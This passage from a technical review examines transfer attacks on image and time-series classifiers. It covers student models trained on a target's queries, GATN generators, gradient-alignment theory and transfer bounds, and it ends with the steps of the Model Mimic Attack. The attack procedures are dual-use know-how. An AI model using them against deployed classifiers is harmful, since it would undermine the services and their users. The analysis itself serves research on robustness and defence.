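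It is therefore plausible, but untested, that the attack misses the classes that are rarely generated. Zhou and colleagues report neither how often the target assigned each label to the generated images nor how success varied by class. An overall accuracy of 25% could come from a student that is weak on all ten classes or from one that has learned two or three well but not the rest. Because every query already returns a label, the attacker could count the labels without extra queries and compare the counts with the success rate for each class to see whether the two are related.

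### What full control can and cannot show

Only the owner of a target can repeat its training with the same random seed, or build a student with exactly its architecture to measure how much matching the architecture helps. Such comparisons are good evidence about causes, but weaker evidence about how often an attack would succeed in practice, because laboratory conditions tend to favour the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues gave their small-image students the target's own training images. The seed images for the traffic-sign students came from the same test set as the images that the researchers later attacked. Li and colleagues allowed millions of queries, which a commercial service might charge for or block. The targets were mostly standard networks that the researchers chose, sometimes from the same family as the student.

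Even the ranking of methods may not carry over from the laboratory to hosted models. In Zhou and colleagues' laboratory experiments, students trained on probabilities did much better than those trained on labels, but on the Azure classifier the label-only student did better. They attribute this to overfitting, because the hosted model was simple and the student trained on its probabilities fit them too closely.

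## Counts across sixty time-series datasets

Image studies mostly report one success rate for a whole test set. Two papers on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart traces or engine noise, report a separate count for each dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) attacks classifiers on 42 univariate datasets, which have one measurement per time step. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) uses nearly the same method on 18 datasets with several measurements per step, such as the channels of a motion sensor. The datasets come from two public benchmark archives, UCR and UEA. The 2019 paper prints its counts in full. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi published a journal version under the same title in 2021.

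### Two targets and a small student

Both papers attack a classifier called 1-NN DTW, short for one nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping. It stores the training series and gives a new series the label of the closest one. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two series to line them up before measuring the distance, so two heartbeats of the same shape are close even if one is slower. For series x and y, it fills in a table of costs:

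$$C_{i,j} = \min\big(C_{i-1,\,j},\; C_{i,\,j-1},\; C_{i-1,\,j-1}\big) + (x_i - y_j)^2$$

Each entry is the smallest total mismatch possible when aligning the first i points of x with the first j points of y. The distance is the square root of the last entry, and for series with several channels, Harford and colleagues add up the per-channel distances. The predicted label stays the same until a different stored series becomes the closest, when it may change abruptly, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

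The other target is a fully convolutional network (FCN). It has three convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 128 filters, then averages over time and applies a softmax. Unlike 1-NN DTW, it has usable gradients.

The student is always LeNet-5, a small, old network with two convolutional layers of 6 and 16 filters followed by three fully connected layers. It trains on half of each dataset's test set, which the target never saw in training. The attacker queries the target once for each of these series and makes no other queries, so some students had very little training data. The Cricket dataset has 72 test series in 12 classes, which leaves about 36 for the student, or three per class. Papernot and colleagues usually used thousands of queries to train their image students.

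The student trains on the usual distillation loss. In the black-box attacks, it learns only from the labels the target predicts. When the student has the target's probabilities, the temperature is 10 and the true labels get half the weight.

1-NN DTW doesn't compute probabilities, so Karim and colleagues derive them from its distances. They take the distance d<sub>c</sub> to the nearest stored series of each class c and apply a softmax to the negative distances:

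$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

If the nearest series of three classes are at distances 2, 5 and 9, the probabilities are about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. At a temperature of 10 they become 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. The highest probability always goes to the class of the nearest neighbour, so the conversion never changes a label. The probabilities aren't true measures of confidence, though, because multiplying every measurement by ten would make them much sharper without changing any prediction.

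The papers call two of their four attacks "white-box", but only one of them uses the target's own gradients.

| Attack | What the attacker gets from the target | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 1-NN DTW | Labels | Student |
| White-box, 1-NN DTW | Probabilities made from distances | Student |
| Black-box, FCN | Labels | Student |
| White-box, FCN | Full access | The FCN itself |

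Comparing the two white-box attacks therefore varies both the attack method and the target. Comparing the two attacks on the FCN shows how much the attacker loses by using the student.

### The generator and its target class

All four attacks use a GATN, the kind of generator that takes an input together with its gradient. The attacker picks a class t, computes how the attacked network's probability for t changes with each point of the series, and passes the series and this gradient to the generator. The generator returns an altered series x̂. It trains on the loss

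$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,L_2(\hat{x},\,x) + L_2\big(f(\hat{x}),\,r(f(x),t)\big)$$

where L<sub>2</sub> measures distance and f is the attacked network, meaning the student in three cases and the FCN in the fourth. The β term penalises large changes. The other term pulls the network's output towards r, a reordered version of its original output. To build r, the attacker replaces the probability of class t with α times the current highest probability, then rescales everything to sum to one. Both papers set α = 1.5.

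Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and t is the third class. The probability of t becomes 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The third class now has the highest probability and the other two keep their order, which should require a smaller change than forcing their probabilities to zero.

If t is the first class, which already has the highest probability, the same rule gives 0.78, 0.15 and 0.07. The loss then rewards the generator for making the network more confident in its existing label, rather than for making it err on that series. In a balanced dataset with two classes, the attack is therefore unlikely to succeed on about half of the series.

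The researchers count an altered series as a success if the target labelled the original correctly and gives the altered version any wrong label, even though the loss favours t specifically. Karim and colleagues fixed t as class 1 for all 42 datasets, and Harford and colleagues fixed it as class 0 for all 18. Both teams tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

### What the student costs the attacker

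Adding up the published counts gives these totals.

| Attack | 42 univariate datasets | 18 multivariate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW, student trained on labels | about 6,600 | 1,015 |
| 1-NN DTW, student trained on probabilities | 6,449 | 858 |
| FCN, student trained on labels | 4,274 | 245 |
| FCN, direct gradients | 12,550 | 3,018 |

Against the FCN, the student attack found 34% as many examples as the direct attack on univariate data and 8% as many on multivariate data. Both attacks use the same generator and loss, so most of the difference should come from replacing the target with a student.

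The totals depend heavily on a few datasets. Five of the 42 univariate datasets supply 72% of the student attack's univariate examples, and PenDigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, supplies 129 of the attack's 245 multivariate examples. The medians, which better represent a typical univariate dataset, are 15 examples for the student attack and about 75 for the direct attack.

The direct attack found more examples on 37 of the 42 univariate datasets. The student attack found more on FreezerSmallTrain (787 against 606), EOGVerticalSignal (24 against 12), Lightning2 (10 against 7) and two gesture datasets (10 against 5, and 10 against 6). Except for FreezerSmallTrain, these leads are small enough to be due to chance, since training a generator involves some randomness. On the multivariate datasets, the student attack never found more examples than the direct attack, and it tied once, when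 each found one.

These comparisons are less clean because the attacks had no perturbation budget. The β term discourages large changes but doesn't cap them. The papers instead report the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and altered series. On univariate data, the two FCN attacks did not differ significantly in MSE, so the size of the changes probably doesn't explain the threefold gap.

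The size of the changes may explain part of the twelvefold gap on multivariate data. The direct attack made larger changes than the student attack on 16 of the 18 datasets, with a median MSE of 0.19 against 0.019. One plausible reason is that training a generator on a student does not reward enlarging a change that already fools the student, even if the target would need a larger one.

### Datasets with almost no examples

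The student attack on the FCN found three or fewer adversarial examples on 11 of the 42 univariate datasets. For these datasets, the table also gives the counts from the direct attack on the FCN and from the attack that used a student of the same design trained on the labels of 1-NN DTW.

| Dataset | FCN, student | FCN, direct | 1-NN DTW, student trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 | 1 | 0 |
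| PickupGestureWiimoteZ | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| PigAirwayPressure | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PigArtPressure | 1 | 87 | 6 |
| PigCVP | 1 | 42 | 3 |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 2 | 49 | 3 |
| EOGHorizontalSignal | 2 | 120 | 36 |
| ShakeGestureWiimoteZ | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Car | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| DodgerLoopDay | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Phoneme | 3 | 54 | 65 |

Across these datasets, the student attack found 19 examples and the direct attack found 417, so the student attack missed many of the FCN's weaknesses on EOGHorizontalSignal and PigArtPressure. On Phoneme, the student attack found only three examples against the FCN but 65 against 1-NN DTW, so the dataset isn't simply too hard for a LeNet-5 student.

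Both papers report only successes on the target, not how often the generator fooled the student, so readers can't tell from a low count whether the generator failed to fool the student or the attacks failed to transfer to the target.

Trace shows the clearest coverage gap, and most of it comes from the choice of class. With class 1 as t, the direct attack found one example and the other three attacks found none. Karim and colleagues then tried class 2. Against 1-NN DTW, the attack found nine examples when the student was trained on labels and three when it was trained on probabilities. Against the FCN, the student attack found one and the direct attack found 37. The student can hardly explain the failures with class 1, because direct gradients did almost as badly, but it probably explains the low counts from the student attacks with class 2.

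The zeros are less stark on the multivariate datasets. On Cricket, the attack on 1-NN DTW found no adversarial examples with a student trained on labels and one with a student trained on probabilities, while direct gradients found 15 against the FCN. On AtrialFibrillation, which has only 15 test series of heart recordings, the student trained on probabilities found none against 1-NN DTW and the one trained on labels found two. The student and direct attacks on the FCN found one each. Changing the target class from 0 to 1 raised these counts to two and five against 1-NN DTW, and to three (student) and 13 (direct) against the FCN.

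Karim and colleagues' conclusion that both of their targets were susceptible on all 42 datasets holds only if examples for class 2 are counted along with those for class 1. With class 1 alone, neither attack found any examples against 1-NN DTW on Trace. Harford and colleagues make the same claim for their 18 datasets, and the counts support it if the two attacks on each target are pooled, though they include only one example for 1-NN DTW on Cricket.

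One example per dataset is a very lenient threshold. If a dataset counts as covered only when an attack finds at least ten examples, the student attack on the FCN covers 30 of the 60 datasets and the direct attack covers 54. The threshold of ten is arbitrary and harder to reach on small datasets, but it is the same for both attacks.

### Statistical tests and two conflicting conclusions

Both papers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare their attacks. It takes the difference between two attacks on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the ranks favour one attack more than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if neither attack tended to find more.

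| Comparison of counts | p, univariate | p, multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| FCN: student against direct | 0.0000006 | 0.0003 |
| Students trained on labels: 1-NN DTW against FCN | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 1-NN DTW: labels against probabilities | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The test ranks differences in raw counts, so a difference of 500 on a large dataset outranks a difference of ten on a small one, even if the ten are a larger share of their dataset's inputs. The gap between the two FCN attacks is consistent enough across datasets that this weighting hardly matters.

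Probabilities were much more useful than labels in the laboratory image experiments of Zhou and colleagues, but the difference was not significant here. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the two attacks are equally good, but the counts are also close on most datasets. The student trained on labels led on about half of the 42 univariate datasets and trailed on about a third. This is decent evidence that access to probabilities gave little advantage against 1-NN DTW in this setup.

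This is weaker evidence about probabilities in general. The student trained on probabilities also gave half its weight to true labels, which may have made it a worse copy. Those probabilities were artificially converted from distances, and a neural network's own outputs might be more helpful. A fairer test would have trained one student on the FCN's probabilities alone and another on the FCN's labels.

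Each paper contradicts itself about which attack finds the fewest examples. It first states, citing the Wilcoxon test, that student attacks on the FCN found more than either attack on 1-NN DTW, but a few sentences later it states that they found the fewest. The published counts support the second statement. On univariate data, the student trained on labels found fewer examples against the FCN than against 1-NN DTW on about three-quarters of the datasets. On multivariate data, the totals were 245 against the FCN and 1,015 against 1-NN DTW. The test does establish a difference, but in the opposite direction from the first statement.

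These counts don't settle whether 1-NN DTW or the FCN is more robust. Harford and colleagues conclude that 1-NN DTW is, and Karim and colleagues similarly call the FCN more prone to attack, but the FCN's high counts come from direct gradients, which neither paper used against 1-NN DTW. When both classifiers are attacked through a student trained on labels, the FCN yields fewer adversarial examples. That doesn't show the FCN is more robust, because the student may have copied it less well. A direct attack on 1-NN DTW would help settle the question, and it may be feasible. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that fooled a softened nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping, although only on one simulated dataset.

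### Rates and the size of the changes

A count of 50 could be a near-total success on a small dataset or a failure on a large one. The multivariate paper lists the size of each test set, so its counts can be turned into approximate rates, but the right denominator is unclear. The paper describes training the student and generator on half of the test set and counting examples on that half. Yet the direct FCN attack found 223 examples on ArticularyWordRecognition, where half the test set is 150 series, and its counts on JapaneseVowels and UWaveGestureLibrary also exceed half the test set. At least some counts must therefore cover more than half, so the rates below are ranges. The lower figure divides the count by the whole test set, and the higher figure divides it by half.

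| Dataset | Test series | FCN, student | FCN, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 3,498 | 129 (3.7–7.4%) | 850 (24.3–48.6%) |
| LSST | 2,466 | 27 (1.1–2.2%) | 376 (15.2–30.5%) |
| CharacterTrajectories | 1,436 | 9 (0.6–1.3%) | 706 (49.2–98.3%) |

Among the multivariate datasets, the student attack fooled the FCN on the most series in PenDigits, but still on fewer than one in 13. Success rates would be somewhat higher if they counted only series that the target had labelled correctly, but neither paper lists the targets' accuracies.

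Counting on the half used for training also favours the attacker, because the generator was trained on those inputs. Both papers therefore tested the trained generators on unseen series, without retraining. The ranking stayed the same: direct gradients found the most examples, followed by the two attacks on 1-NN DTW, with similar counts, and then the student attack on the FCN.

In the student attack on the multivariate FCN, the size of the changes, measured by MSE, varies by a factor of almost 20,000 across datasets. It ranges from 0.00016 on ArticularyWordRecognition, which yielded four examples, to 3.05 on Cricket, which yielded one.

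Comparisons of two students on the same data can also be distorted when one makes larger changes than the other. On NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2, a set of fetal heart recordings, the student trained on labels found 69 examples against 1-NN DTW and the one trained on probabilities found 759. The student trained on probabilities also made much larger changes, with an MSE of 0.097 compared with 0.002, so the gap in counts is not good evidence that training on probabilities works better. On the companion dataset, where the changes were of similar size, the counts were 758 and 760.

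### Direct attacks have gaps too

An attack with full access to the target can also fail almost completely. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet separately on each of 85 UCR datasets and ran two direct gradient attacks on it, single-step FGSM and its iterative form, the basic iterative method (BIM). Neither attack could change any point in a series by more than 0.1. On average, FGSM cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%.

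Both attacks failed on DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest dataset in the archive. The network correctly classified only 30% of its test series before the attacks, so there was little accuracy to remove. Three of the six datasets hardest to attack were simulated. The researchers suggest that people designed the simulated classes to look distinct, so small changes don't move a series from one class to another.

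The second-hardest dataset was ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 points, the fewest in the archive. Changes to individual points add up to less in a short series. In one example from this dataset, the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to fool the network.

Karim and colleagues' GATN attacks did succeed on ItalyPowerDemand, finding 182 adversarial examples against the FCN with direct gradients and 41 with the student. But they changed the series much more. The direct attack's MSE of 0.208 corresponds to a typical change of 0.46 per point. A limit of 0.1 per point would keep the MSE at or below 0.01, and the student attack on the FCN exceeded 0.01 on all 42 datasets. If the two groups scaled the series the same way, ItalyPowerDemand is a coverage gap only at the smaller budget.

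Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested whether the series they had altered to fool the ResNet would transfer to an FCN of the same general design as the one in the GATN studies. The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM, not much less than the ResNet's. In the GATN studies, by contrast, switching from direct gradients to a student removed most of the successes.

The ResNet was a ready-made surrogate with several advantages over the LeNet-5 students. It was trained on the same training set as the FCN, with true labels, and its convolutional filters had the same lengths as the FCN's. The attacks on it could also cause any error, while the GATN loss pulled every series towards one class. With so many differences, the comparison can't show why the students did poorly, but it makes it unlikely that adversarial time series inherently transfer poorly between networks.

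### Distilling the attack instead of the target

Generators are still used to attack time-series classifiers, partly because a trained generator is fast. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained generators to fool three kinds of neural network on three two-class UCR datasets. In the basic version, the generator learns from gradients computed through the target. Once trained, it alters a new series in one pass without needing those gradients. The attack is therefore black-box only after training, although the researchers describe their setting as black-box.

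Their distilled version copies an attack. The attacker first runs iterative FGSM on the target for every training series and stores the resulting perturbations δ<sup>T</sup>. A generator then learns to produce similar perturbations δ<sup>S</sup> by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^S(x) - \delta^T(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^S(x)\|_2^2$$

where α penalises large perturbations. The teacher here is the attack, which avoids the problem of training a faithful copy of the target, but the attacker still needs the target's gradients once, to create the stored perturbations, unless some other attack can supply them.

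These results again show that a gap can depend heavily on the attack. Baronov and colleagues measured the share of series whose predicted label changed, including series that the target had already misclassified, using budgets of 0.3 to 0.4. On PowerCons, a set of household electricity readings, iterative FGSM changed only 11.3% of an LSTM's predictions, although it had direct access to this recurrent network. Single-step FGSM changed 36.1%, and a generator trained on the target and applied repeatedly changed 67.4%. The figures for generators are somewhat inflated because they are the best among several designs, but the LSTM was clearly much less robust than it had appeared under the iterative attack. On the GunPoint dataset, single-step FGSM changed 6.4% of a convolutional network's predictions, and the iterative attack changed 98.9%.

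A weak teacher limited the distilled generators on that LSTM. The generators did best on Strawberry, which has 613 training series, and nearly matched the iterative attack there. On GunPoint, which has 50 training series, the best generators kept most of the teacher's success, but the weaker ones lost much of it.

Baronov and colleagues describe the teacher's success rate as a hard upper limit for a distilled generator, yet they report that one of their generator designs beat the teacher on two of the three Strawberry targets. The limit holds only if the generator copies the teacher perfectly, because an imperfect copy makes different perturbations, some of which may work where the teacher's failed.

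Small copying errors can also reduce the loss an attack achieves by more than the paper's theory implies. Its theorem covers generators trained directly on the target. If a generator's perturbation is within η of the best possible one, the theorem limits the shortfall in loss to a constant times η², plus a separate training error. But the proof uses an upper bound on the loss where it needs a lower bound. The theorem fails, for example, when the loss rises linearly up to the edge of the perturbation budget. The best perturbation is then at the edge, and a generator that stops η short of it falls short of the maximum loss by an amount proportional to η, which is much more than η² when η is small.

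## Theory of when a student's examples transfer

Training a student on the target's labels teaches it to match the target at the queried inputs, but whether an attack transfers depends on how the two models behave at other inputs. Suppose images have only two pixels, and in every natural image the two are equally bright. The target labels an image "light" if the first pixel is above 0.5, and the student labels it "light" if the second pixel is above 0.5. They agree on every natural image, so fidelity is 100%. But the target's gradient points along the first pixel and the student's along the second. An attacker who darkens the second pixel of a light image to below 0.5 changes the student's label but not the target's.

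Training on probabilities would not fix this. If both models convert their pixel into a probability in the same way, the probabilities also match on every natural image. Only an unnatural query, such as an image with brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, reveals the difference. Pixels in real photographs also vary together, so there are many directions in which the student learns little about the target from natural images. This may partly explain why Jagielski's clothing students agreed with their target much less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

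### The linear case

The cost of pointing in the wrong direction is easiest to calculate for a linear target, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Let g(x) = w·x + b be the target's score for the correct label, with an error when the score falls below zero. The distance from x to the boundary is then d = g(x)/‖w‖. Let u be the direction, of length one, in which the student's gradient sends the attacker, and θ the angle between u and the shortest route to the target's boundary. After a step of length e, the score is

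$$g(x + e\,u) = g(x) + e\,w\cdot u = \|w\|\,(d - e\cos\theta)$$

The step moves the input a distance of e cos θ towards the target's boundary, so it fools the target only if e cos θ > d. A direct attack steps straight towards the boundary, so cos θ = 1 and it needs only e > d.

If e = 0.5, the cosine is 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) and the inputs' distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the direct attack fools the target on every input closer than 0.5, which is 50% of them. The student attack moves each input 0.15 towards the boundary, so it fools the target on 15%. It misses the inputs with distances between 0.15 and 0.5, although the target is vulnerable on all of them. To match the direct attack, it would need a step of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

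The ratio of the two success rates equals the cosine here only because the distances are spread evenly from zero. Suppose instead that one class has distances between 0 and 0.3 and another has distances between 0.2 and 0.5. The direct attack fools the target on every input in both classes. With the same cosine of 0.3, the student attack succeeds on half of the first class and none of the second. A coverage gap can therefore appear even when the student is equally good for every class.

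Under the max norm, the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget and uses only the signs of the student's gradient. The cosine is then replaced by the share of the target's total weight on pixels where the signs agree, minus the share where they disagree. If the signs agree on pixels carrying 65% of the weight, the student attack has 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 of the direct attack's effect.

A cosine of 0.3 is far better than chance. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values.

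### Curvature and more than two classes

Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change as the input moves. The target's boundary may bend towards the attacker's path or away from it, and a good angle at the original image doesn't guarantee a good one halfway along. An attack can also succeed despite a poor initial angle. Zhou and colleagues' VGG-13 student rarely fooled its target with a single step but usually did with many small ones.

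Curvature can let a surrogate attack beat a direct one, which can't happen in the linear case because a cosine never exceeds 1. A direct attack may stall at a small peak in the target's loss, while an attack on a smoother surrogate continues past it. This could explain why the student attack found more examples than the direct attack on a time-series dataset such as FreezerSmallTrain.

With several classes, the target model has a separate boundary between the correct class and each wrong one, and an untargeted attack succeeds by crossing any of them. Suppose the boundaries to three wrong classes are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the input, and the student's step has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3 with the shortest path to each. The step moves the input 0.15 towards each boundary, so it crosses only the nearest. The untargeted attack succeeds, but a targeted attack on the third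 class fails.

Crossing the right boundary may not be enough for a targeted attack, because the chosen class must also outscore every other wrong class. The student therefore has to match how the target ranks the wrong classes, as well as how it separates them from the correct one. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues on large models and a large dataset. They easily found untargeted examples that transferred, but targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label on the second model.

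### Testing gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same relation in terms of the target's loss ℓ. For a small step of Euclidean length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$$

where θ is now the angle between the two models' loss gradients. The right-hand side is what a direct attack achieves. The size of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is to anyone, and the cosine, called gradient alignment, gives the fraction of the direct attack's effect that the surrogate attack keeps.

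They add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which the linear formula leaves out. They measure it by retraining the surrogate on different samples from the same source and recording how much its loss at a given input varies. If the loss peaks at different inputs each time, a peak that the attacker finds is probably specific to one surrogate and unlikely to exist in the target. Students trained on few queries, such as the time-series students that saw about three examples per class, should be especially prone to this.

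The main test used MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. The researchers trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on a different 5,900, using the true labels and never querying the targets, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests. The researchers trained a simple and a complex version of each, mostly by changing how strongly training penalised large weights.

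The simple version of each model had smaller gradients and was harder to fool by direct attack. Simple surrogates also produced better attacks, and their losses varied less. Both differences were statistically significant. Attacks from simple surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data. Across pairs of models, higher alignment went with a higher ratio of surrogate-attack errors to direct-attack errors, as the formula predicts. The main results held in a second test on Android malware, in which the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any.

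These tests support alignment as an explanation of why some surrogates work better than others. They are weaker evidence about individual inputs, because the researchers averaged the angle over unmodified test images. An attacker also can't measure the angle without the target's gradient. A surrogate's simplicity is also distinct from its robustness, which *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found had no clear correlation with how well its examples transferred.

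Gradient size is a poor guide to which of two different kinds of model is easier to fool. Multiplying all of a linear target's scores by ten makes its gradient ten times larger but leaves its decision boundary in the same place. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between models of the same kind. Their complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

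Vulnerability also depends on which changes the attacker may make. Random forests were easy targets on digits, and inspecting the trees showed why. One tree separated 8 from 9 by testing whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, the forests were much more robust, because the attack changed only a few features, which were unlikely to include one from every tree.

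### Features learned from the same data

Alignment doesn't explain why the gradients of independently trained models should point in similar directions at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

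$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn such features whenever they help. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that reverses those features can fool both.

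In the two-pixel example, both pixels predict the label, and ordinary training would usually give weight to each. The gradients would then partly align instead of being orthogonal. This may be why transfer between real models is much more common than the example suggests.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They altered each image slightly until a standard network assigned it a different class, then used that class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so a network that relied on what people can see would misclassify ordinary images. They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled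 ones. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, same wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing because a network that relied on visible content would learn to label dogs as cats and should score below the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. The random version is less convincing because Gabriel Goh later found that a small part of its accuracy could come from traces of robust features.

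In a direct test of transfer, five architectures were trained on the altered images from a ResNet-50, using the version with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by adversarial images made on the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this, but five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that learns better in general might learn more from the altered images for that reason alone.

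The theory accounts for only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. An attack on a student can find weaknesses that transfer or weaknesses that don't, and fooling the student doesn't show which kind it found. If the theory is right, students should do better when their queries contain the features the target learned from. That fits the failure of students trained on noise, but the theory doesn't predict how many queries a student needs or which classes it will miss.

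*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features respond to the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this connection to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer well.

### Bounds from alignment and smoothness

Mathematical bounds on transfer need models to be smooth as well as a measure of how well their gradients align. If their boundaries are jagged enough, two models can have almost the same boundaries while their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, and attacks would transfer easily between them. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train ensembles whose members have different weaknesses, therefore also limits how fast the gradients can change. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r changes its loss gradient by at most βr, so a linear loss has β = 0.

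For a targeted attack with a Euclidean budget ε, the upper bound on the probability of transfer is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ<sub>F</sub> and ξ<sub>G</sub> are the average losses of the surrogate and the target on clean data, B is the largest gradient size, and S̄ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input. The term ℓ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class before the attack. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

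The square root comes from the half-angle formula. A perturbation that fools both models has to move the input along both gradients, and the best compromise is to bisect the angle between them. If the cosine of the full angle is S̄, the cosine of half the angle is √((1 + S̄)/2).

Alignment has little effect on this bound. The factor in brackets falls by only 15%, from 2 when the gradients are identical to 1.71 when they are at right angles. In the linear example, a right angle would stop transfer completely. The results differ because the theorem covers any perturbation that fools both models, including one that is a compromise between the two, while the linear calculation follows only the student's gradient.

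The bound is hard to use on a real classifier because it depends on worst-case quantities. If either model is confident that even one input belongs to the chosen class, ℓ<sub>min</sub> is close to zero and the denominator becomes negative. A single input on which the gradients match raises S̄ to 1.

*TRS* also gives a lower bound, of the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is now the lowest cosine on any input. Its constants are too pessimistic to guarantee much. C subtracts a term that compares the largest value of one quantity on the surrogate with the smallest value of a similar one on the target. When surrogate and target are the same network, every example would transfer, but C is zero or below, provided its denominator is positive, so the bound guarantees nothing.

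The experiments in *TRS* give better support for the role of smoothness. An ensemble whose members were trained only to have different gradients had 0% accuracy under PGD on both MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01). Adding a penalty that made the networks smooth around each image raised this to 93.0% and 50.5%. But PGD attacked the whole ensemble directly, and smoothness also makes each member harder to fool by itself, so reduced transfer between members may not explain all of the gain.

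Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the smoothness of CIFAR-10 targets by training them at different learning rates, since lower rates tend to produce less smooth models. They attacked the targets using an ensemble of ten surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A target trained at the default rate of 0.1 kept its label on 0% of the attacked images. A target trained at 0.0001 kept its label on 48%, but its accuracy on clean images was 83% instead of 95%. It was also easier to fool with a query attack, keeping its label on 13% of images instead of 26%.

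This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, who found that simpler, smoother targets were harder to fool. But their clearest result on targets came from direct attacks, where alignment is always perfect. In a surrogate attack, a less smooth target may be safer even though it is more vulnerable in principle, because its gradients no longer match the surrogate's. Zimmer and Karame measured alignment and found that it decreased as smoothness did.

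Their theory supports this conclusion less well than their data do. They extend the *TRS* upper bound to two models that differ in smoothness, and they state that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. But in the formula, a less smooth target lowers the denominator, which raises the bound. The bound can fall only if worse alignment outweighs this increase, and alignment has a limited effect on the bound.

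An attacker can also look for perturbations that don't depend on the surrogate's exact details. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) bounds the target's loss using the surrogate's loss, how flat that loss is around the adversarial example, and how much the two models differ. Its attack looks for regions where both the loss and its gradient stay steady, because a loss that looks flat at one point can change sharply nearby. Choosing flatter regions can reduce the harm from small differences between the models, but it doesn't make the student a better copy.

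*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) links transfer to sensitive pixels that the surrogate and target share. It recommends surrogates with a compact set of such pixels, so that the attack concentrates its changes where related models are also likely to be sensitive. It also warns that a favourable choice of surrogate can produce high success rates by itself, even under a standard test protocol. A new attack introduced with a new surrogate should therefore be compared with an old attack on that same surrogate.

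### The Model Mimic Attack

None of these bounds tells an attacker how to improve a student that has failed. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, use the failures as training data, and they prove that this eventually produces an example that transfers. They attack one image x at a time:

1. Query the target for its class probabilities on x and a small set of other images.
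2. Train a student until it matches those probabilities closely.
3. Use PGD to make altered versions of x that fool the student within the budget.
4. Submit them to the target. A version succeeds if the target gives it the same wrong label as the student.
5. Add the failures to the training set, with the target's probabilities for them, and return to step 2.

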